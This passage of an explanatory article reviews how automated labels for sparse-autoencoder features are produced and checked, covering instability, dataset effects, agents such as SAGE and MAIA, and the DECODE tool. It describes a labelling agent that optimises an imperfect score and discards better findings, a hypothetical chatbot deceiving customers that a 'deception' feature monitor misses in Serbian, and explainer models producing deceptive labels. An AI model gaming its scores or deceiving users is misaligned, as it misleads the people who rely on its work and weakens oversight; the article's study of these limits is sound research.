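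The ordinary labels generally did better on the input test and the output-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15–30 percentage points). Labels based on both kinds of evidence were usually best on both tests. The main exception was Transluce's labels, which remained ahead on the input test, probably because Transluce selected them for how well they predicted activations.

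Even the best labels were unreliable on the output test. They scored about 66% for features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. If the judge guesses whenever a label doesn't help, that score means the labels identified only about half of the features. For features from inside single layers, the best scores were 45–50%, which by the same calculation means the labels identified roughly a fifth.

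*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the team's blog post about the work, describes a Gemma feature for which the two kinds of label differ. The feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration" and "Election", and its ordinary label is about political events. But the tokens the feature promotes include "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year". A user who strengthened the feature to make the model talk about politics might get many dates instead.

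The post also describes a possible feature that activates on dangerous requests and makes the model refuse them. A user who knew only what activates the feature might switch it off to make the model safer, which would remove the refusals.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output-based label was more general or described another side of the feature. All of these labels had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

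Output-based labels can only describe what the model's tokens can express, so they don't suit a feature that tracks position in a text. VocabProj also works badly in early layers. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the share of features that point to a coherent group of output tokens. In two Gemma models, it was about a quarter, although this figure depends on thresholds the researchers set. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was close to zero in the first layers and over half in the last.

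For features that did qualify, Liu and Deng checked the prediction by switching the feature off. In 88–100% of the pairs they tried in each layer, this changed the logit of the feature's main token more than switching off a comparable feature without a coherent group did. This is good evidence that the method works where it applies, but the test is fairly easy because they picked the token that the feature's direction favours most.

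### Features that disappear after retraining

An SAE's features depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from, so two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, that differed only in their random starting point.

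They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Taking one SAE as the reference, they gave each feature $i$ a reappearance rate:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the retrained SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. If a researcher's report relies on 20 typical features, she should expect about five to have no match in a retrained SAE.

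Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the SAEs, were mostly unimportant to the model's general performance. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which reappeared in at least 95%. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for this difference, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, because many unstable features respond to fragments of words.

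This is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor may care about a feature because it responds to something rare. A feature active in one conversation in 10,000 will barely affect a model's average performance, whatever it detects.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, either. Suppose one SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A retrained SAE might have these instead:

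- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The highest similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none match, but both sets cover the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in real SAEs. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually after retraining, but the space they covered together did. So a concept can remain after retraining even though its labelled feature is gone.

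The researchers also built a new SAE from features that had reappeared across many runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the layer's activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, so using more stable features need not make an SAE much worse. But this method requires training several SAEs first.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

An unchanged unit can get a new label if the pipeline collects its examples from different texts. BERT's neuron 221 is an extreme case, because the researchers replaced the whole collection. Their results suggest that much smaller changes could also matter. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences least like the others accounted for 48% of the top examples. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons.

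Removing about 1,600 of the 164,000 sentences would therefore replace almost half the examples an explainer sees. The labels might not change, though, if the replacements show the same pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues still found the illusion after removing these sentences.

The dataset can also make a working feature look useless. Tools call a feature dead if nothing in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data and built new inputs from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These inputs activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from inside single layers. Most of the successful inputs were only a start marker and one other token, so some of these features may never be active on ordinary text, and the user can't tell which ones from the label "dead".

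### Labels without a date

An online tool may also change a label after someone has relied on it. Karne reports that Neuronpedia can replace its labels and that, in May 2026, its API gave no version number or date for them. A researcher who fetches the same feature's label a year later and gets different text can't tell when it changed or which version an earlier study used.

This matters most when the labels decide which features enter a study. In layer 53, the filter in Karne's study accepted 946 features with Claude Sonnet's labels and 1,207 with Gemini's, although the two sets had almost the same number of labels. If the site had switched from one set to the other halfway through, the study would have examined a different group of features. The ratio between the two scripts happened to be almost the same with either set, but a finding such as "the model has 12 features about fraud" could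 easily change.

Karne dealt with this by fetching all the labels within two days, recording the release of the site's software, and publishing the saved copies. Other researchers can check the results against those copies, but not against the live site. Saving the labels takes almost no effort, but it has to be done at the start because old labels can't be recovered later unless someone saved them.

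### An auditor and a feature labelled "deception"

Karne uses a feature labelled "deception" to show how a user could go wrong. Suppose an auditor has to check whether a company's chatbot deceives people. She searches the labels for "deception" and finds a feature whose top examples are all English passages about lies and fraud. The label fits them, so she sets up an alert for whenever the feature is active. The alert works well on her English test messages.

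The chatbot then has 9,000 conversations in English and 1,000 in Serbian written in Cyrillic. Suppose it deceives people in 2% of the conversations in each language, and that the feature misses these cases at the rates Karne measured in layer 53. Those rates don't come from a deception feature, so the result is only an illustration, and it ignores false alarms.

| | Conversations | Deceptive | Alerts | Alert rate |
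|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 180 | 167 | 1.9% |
| Serbian | 1,000 | 20 | 13 | 1.3% |

The auditor would conclude that the chatbot is about 30% less deceptive in Serbian, and she might tell the company to spend its budget for human reviewers on the English conversations. The error could be much larger if the feature were active mainly on English text. If the feature detected only one Serbian case in ten, she would see two alerts in 1,000 conversations and might decide that the Serbian service needed no reviewers.

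A user could make a mistake by switching off a feature labelled "deception" to stop a chatbot deceiving customers. The feature's top examples don't show whether it makes the chatbot deceive people or helps the chatbot recognise deception by others. If it helps the chatbot spot scams, switching it off would leave customers worse protected.

How much of this she could notice depends on the problem:

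| Problem | What she could notice in the tool | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The feature misses other languages | All the top examples are in English, and the feature is inactive on a Serbian test sentence | How often it misses deception in languages she hasn't tried |
| The label doesn't describe the effect on the output | The model's text changes in an unexpected way when she strengthens the feature | Effects on prompts and at strengths she hasn't tried |
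| The label depends on the dataset | The top examples all come from one kind of text | Which examples another dataset would have produced |
| The feature is unstable | Nothing, if the tool has only one SAE for the layer | Whether the feature would reappear after retraining |
| The site has replaced the label | A difference from her own saved copy | That anything has changed, if she saved nothing |

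The user would have to suspect a problem before running most of these checks, and the alerts would give her little reason to. When an alert is false, she can read the conversation that triggered it, so she will soon learn if the feature also responds to, say, crime novels. But she gets no alert when the feature misses a case, so a deceptive conversation in Serbian that it missed looks the same on her screen as an honest one.

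## Can automation check the labels, or must people?

A person who doubts a label can make up a few new inputs, check the unit's activation on each, and correct the label if the activations don't match it. Language models can now run this kind of test too. Researchers call such a system an agent because it chooses each experiment based on the result of the last one instead of following a fixed sequence.

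### How an agent tests a label

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe an agent that labels SAE features. OpenAI's GPT-5 does every step that involves reading or writing:

1. The software fetches the ten texts on which the feature is most active. GPT-5 writes four hypotheses about what activates the feature, and at least one has to concern what should leave it inactive.
2. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a sentence and predicts whether it will activate the feature.
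3. The software runs the sentence through the language model and measures the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the measurement with the prediction. It accepts a hypothesis that predicts well and rejects one that keeps failing. If the match is partial, it rewrites the hypothesis. If the result contradicts the prediction, it can keep the hypothesis for another round and write a different sentence to find out why.
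5. The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or when it runs out of rounds. GPT-5 then looks for gaps in the evidence and combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, which can list several meanings.

One feature in the language model Qwen3 4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried sentences with "won't" and "don't", and the feature stayed at zero. Under the new label, it responds to the ending of "can't". Another feature, in a Gemma model, had a label about locks in computer code, which didn't show whether ordinary locks would activate it too. SAGE tried "He turned the lock on the door" and found that they didn't.

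GPT-5 can't influence the measured activation, but it chooses which sentences to try. If none of its four hypotheses mentions cars, it is unlikely to write a sentence about a car. The loop is therefore better at narrowing a label that is too broad than at finding a missing meaning.

MAIA, the agent for image networks that did about as well as human labellers, works in a similar way. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model tools to find a neuron's top examples and to generate and edit pictures. According to MIT, MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes of one neuron's activation. It then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rose. Because the rest of the picture stayed nearly the same, this is better evidence that the neuron responds to neckwear than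 any number of photographs of men in ties.

MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label visual concepts and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds.

### How much the testing helps

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's labelling method on ten random features from each of four layers in three language models. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods, so a stronger explainer can't account for the difference in their scores. They measured generative accuracy, which is the share of sentences written from the label that push the feature above half its highest known activation. They also measured predictive accuracy, which is a simulation score on texts the explainer hadn't seen.

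Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy favours SAGE because SAGE itself works by writing sentences from a hypothesis and checking whether they activate the feature. Narrow labels also score well on this measure, as they do on other tests based on generated inputs. The gain in predictive accuracy is the better guide to how much more a user would learn about the feature's activations on existing text.

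In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published results for a system in which one agent finds features and another explains them. The second agent starts from an ordinary label and revises it up to four times. In each round, it tests the label on 24 prompts, half of which should activate the feature. All the versions are then ranked on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

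These win rates don't clearly show that revising the labels helped. Each original label was compared with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The revisions often resemble one another, which could lower that figure towards 50%.

The tests are also noisy. For one feature, two of the revised labels were almost the same, both describing informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet in one label's test, the feature activated much more strongly on the prompts that should have activated it than on the controls, while in the other's it activated somewhat less strongly. Twenty-four prompts are evidently too few to distinguish labels that differ by a few words.

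The individual cases are more persuasive. The original label for that feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting but not French, which every revision added. In another test, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used the feature-finding agent on a language model whose training had set most of its weights to zero, which makes its neurons easier to study. Researchers had already spent about a day identifying four neurons in one layer that handle quotation marks in computer code. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes. It had little chance of finding the others, because one responds to single and double quotation marks alike, so it doesn't distinguish the categories the agent was comparing, and the other acts at a point in the network that the agent didn't measure.

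Letting a model design its own experiments doesn't always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. One version designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component, while the other received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass. The two versions agreed with the published explanations about equally well. This result may reflect weaknesses in the test as much as the agents' abilities, because the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues.

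Researchers have only begun to compare agents. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) sets 20 tasks in which an agent must search more than 131,000 features for one that matches a given concept.

MAIA's developers also tested its judgement without relying on label scores. They trained a network on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and then switched the backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked the 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only those 22 was right on 83.7% of the switched pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When a standard statistical method chose 22 neurons from the same data, the classifier was right on 75.7%. So MAIA's experiments gave it useful information about what the neurons do.

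Even so, Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA needs human supervision, because it can favour evidence for its first guess and draw conclusions from too few pictures. To limit the first problem, they let it use a fresh copy of the model, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of pictures had in common. They also warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem in a network isn't evidence that there is none.

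### When experts score below the software

In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked ordinary labels by hand. They used Delphi to label the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, then compared each label with one written by a person. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, have clear limits, withstand attempts to disprove it, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit into one or two short sentences.

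Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described an input pattern when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output. Three were unclear or far too long, including one of 89 words where 14 would have done. Only two were factually wrong, including one that described a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings". If the first 50 features are typical, the failure rate by these standards is probably between 26% and 52% for the whole SAE. A user who objects only to factual errors would reject far fewer labels.

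They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write sentences designed to break its own hypothesis, compare pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, and change a feature's activation to see the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the automatic labels. Interpretability researchers labelled the same features with Neuronpedia's tools, and Haiku scored their labels too. These are the averages for 27 features:

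| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent nearly matched Delphi but didn't beat it, and the experts came last. (The summary of the post makes the experts look even worse, because it sets their detection score of 58% beside the other two methods' averages.)

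It seems more likely that the scores underrated good expert labels than that the experts wrote poor ones. For a feature that responds to "so far", Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Any text that fits the shorter label also fits the longer one, so the longer one should match at least as many activating texts. It could lose points on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", but few random texts contain either. Most of the difference must therefore have come from Haiku applying the longer label badly.

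The embedding scores, which don't depend on a language model's answers, support the same conclusion. The experts were less than two points behind on that measure. In the Delphi paper, a person's labels tied with those of a large Llama model on detection, so people can write labels that score well. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts had a different aim, so they covered weak activations and exceptions and described effects on the output. Describing an effect on the output doesn't raise a label's detection score, and a small model may have trouble applying a label with several conditions.

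This doesn't prove that the experts were right. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels by criteria they had chosen themselves, and experts make mistakes. In published work, human researchers had described one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, as a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues checked this description on 150 new texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A good test for the 27 features would be to have other people predict activations from each label without knowing who wrote it.

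Parkhamchuk and Payne read the low human scores as weak evidence that the features limit how well any label can score. The human scores are not much evidence of such a limit, since the experts weren't trying to maximise them. Each feature's best score from the three methods is more relevant, and this averaged 91.6% for features that mostly respond to one token and 76.7% for those whose activations were spread most widely. But each group had only five features.

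An agent can run the right experiments and still discard what it learns if using those findings doesn't raise the imperfect score that determines the final label. On one feature, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then spent 45 attempts rewording its label for a two-percent gain. It rarely used its tool for changing activations, because the results didn't raise its score. In several runs, it reached a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried different labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

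### DECODE's division between experts and software

Kim and colleagues designed their software, DECODE, to involve people in checking labels again. They also cite findings that explainer models can produce deceptive labels. They tested DECODE on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B.

Three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each labelled every feature. Llama then scored the labels by detection and fuzzing, and the software added an embedding score. The use of several explainers comes from interview research, where several people categorise the same answers independently and agreement suggests reliability. DECODE groups similar phrases from the three labels and shows the expert which ones the explainers agree on. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, because all three models can miss the same thing.

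The expert gives each feature one of five diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | What the expert finds | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture what the examples share | None |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no common pattern | SAE |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
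| Missed context | The labels leave out a topic, field or tone | Explainer |

The work has three stages. The expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Its label could look fine until someone compared the two. The expert then reads 20 examples for a feature, including weak activations, and decides whether the labels fit. Finally, the expert sorts the failures by cause, because a better prompt can fix a label that misses a prefix but can't help when a feature is noisy and has no meaning to describe.

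At each stage, DECODE trains a simple classifier on the expert's decisions and uses it to diagnose the features that the expert hasn't seen. DECODE first shows the expert typical cases, then cases that the classifier diagnoses with low confidence, and finally cases where its diagnosis differs from those of two other classifiers.

Three researchers tried the system for about two hours each. By the end, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained. The researchers gave a final diagnosis by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, around 0.6% of the total, and the software diagnosed the rest.

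Noisy activation was also the most common fault in all three sessions, at 43% to 46% of features. Among the features the experts diagnosed by hand, its share was 18% to 24%. The hand-labelled features weren't a random sample, so neither range is a dependable estimate for the SAE.

### How well the diagnoses held up

To measure quality, Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. They compared the sessions with it using macro-F1. If $P_c$ and $R_c$ are the precision and recall for diagnosis $c$, then

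$$F_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5} F_c$$

Macro-F1 weights each diagnosis equally, however rare it is. Suppose 90 of 100 features were well explained and the other ten were noisy. A rule that called every feature well explained would be right 90% of the time. Its $F$ would be 0.95 for the well-explained features and 0 for the noisy ones, so its macro-F1 would be 0.47. Equal weighting matters here because missed syntax and missed context together account for just 27 of the 233 features.

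| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, no person | 0.36 |
| One expert's full session | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand diagnoses only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Diagnoses spread by a classifier only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The fixed thresholds and the experts' sessions scored nearly the same but made different mistakes. The thresholds passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them. The sessions identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features but recognised only 55% to 75% of the good ones, compared with 84% for the thresholds. Passing noisy features is the worse mistake for someone who plans to rely on the labels that pass. However, the 58% depends on the pass mark, which Kim and colleagues set at an average score of 0.35. This is lenient, since guessing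 gives about 0.5. A higher mark would probably have passed fewer noisy features and rejected more good ones.

Combining three experts' sessions raised the score from about 0.4 to 0.62, mainly because human diagnoses replaced the classifiers'. Each expert's hand diagnoses already scored about 0.62. At least one expert had diagnosed every feature in the reference set by hand, so the combined sessions used no classifier diagnoses for that set. Kim and colleagues counted a net gain of 158 correct diagnoses from this replacement over the three sessions, and nine from voting on features that several experts had seen. The 0.62 therefore applies only to features that people looked at. The other 16,151 features have only the classifiers' diagnoses, even after three combined sessions. Those diagnoses may be more accurate on ordinary features than 0.23 to 0.29 suggests, because DECODE deliberately showed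 the experts hard cases, but the study didn't test this.

The reference set is a weak standard. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 each diagnosed the features from the evidence on the screen, and the author then read the model's reasons before deciding on the final answers. The author didn't see the experts' diagnoses, which removes one source of bias. But the answers still depend on one person's reading of the categories, and another author might have applied them differently.

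### Why the order of the evidence matters

Reading the model's reasons first could also have influenced the author through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Kim and colleagues saw this in one of their experts, who read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches, and rejected the labels. At the next stage, the expert looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the diagnosis to well explained. The expert reversed two other decisions in the same way.

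The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first and showed no such pattern. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but the remedy is simple, since a tool can hide the label until the user has looked at the examples. In its first stage, DECODE instead prints the highest-scoring label above each feature's examples to give the expert a starting point.

One of the experts wanted to type in sentences and see whether a feature was active, which DECODE doesn't allow. SAGE can do that but has GPT-5 judge the results. The two approaches would work well together, with an agent writing the test sentences and a person reading the measured activations.

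### What a spot check can tell you

Another of the experts suggested that DECODE should show a random sample of the diagnoses that its classifier had made. Researchers often check about a hundred features by hand. Suppose that a checker finds 8 wrong labels in a random 100. With $\hat p = 0.08$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.04 \text{ to } 0.15$$

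The best estimate is that 8% of all labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. If the SAE has 16,384 features, that means between about 670 and 2,460 wrong labels, of which the checker has identified only the eight in the sample. Checking 400 labels and finding 32 errors would narrow the interval to between 6% and 11%.

Even an 8% error rate can make a conclusion unreliable if it depends on many labels. If a conclusion needs 20 labels to be right, and each has an 8% chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.92^{20}$, or 19%. At the two ends of the interval for the error rate, that chance would be 43% and 4%.

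The labels a user selects can also be less accurate than average. Suppose three features in the SAE respond to deception and are labelled correctly, and one in 500 of the roughly 1,300 wrong labels happens to mention deception. A search for "deception" would then return three correct results and two or three wrong ones. Nearly half would be wrong, although the error rate for the whole SAE is 8%. This is most likely with rare concepts, which have so few correct labels that a few wrong ones can equal them in number.

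The interval accounts only for chance in which labels were sampled, and is calculated as if the checker were always right. DECODE's experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, so two careful people could report different error rates for the same hundred labels. It helps if they write down beforehand what counts as wrong, and if both check some of the same labels.

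### Who should check what

Software can write all the labels, and a person can check a random sample to estimate the error rate. That estimate helps a team decide whether an SAE's labels are good enough to search, or which of two pipelines to use. The team needs a new sample whenever it changes the explainer, the dataset or the SAE, because the old sample came from labels the team no longer uses.

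A decision about a particular unit needs more than the average score. Someone should inspect by hand every unit the decision depends on, whatever its score, because fixed thresholds passed more than half of the noisy features in Kim and colleagues' test. An auditor who wants to base an alert on a "deception" feature should look at examples that activate it weakly and strongly before she reads the label. She can then have an agent write sentences designed to show where the label fails, in every language the chatbot's customers use, and read the activations herself. If she plans to switch the feature off, she also has to try that on a set of test conversations and see what changes.

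Having a second person check a label is worth the extra time when a mistake would be serious, as long as they form their own view before seeing the first person's answer. For the thousands of features that nobody intends to act on, an unchecked label is good enough for deciding where to look.
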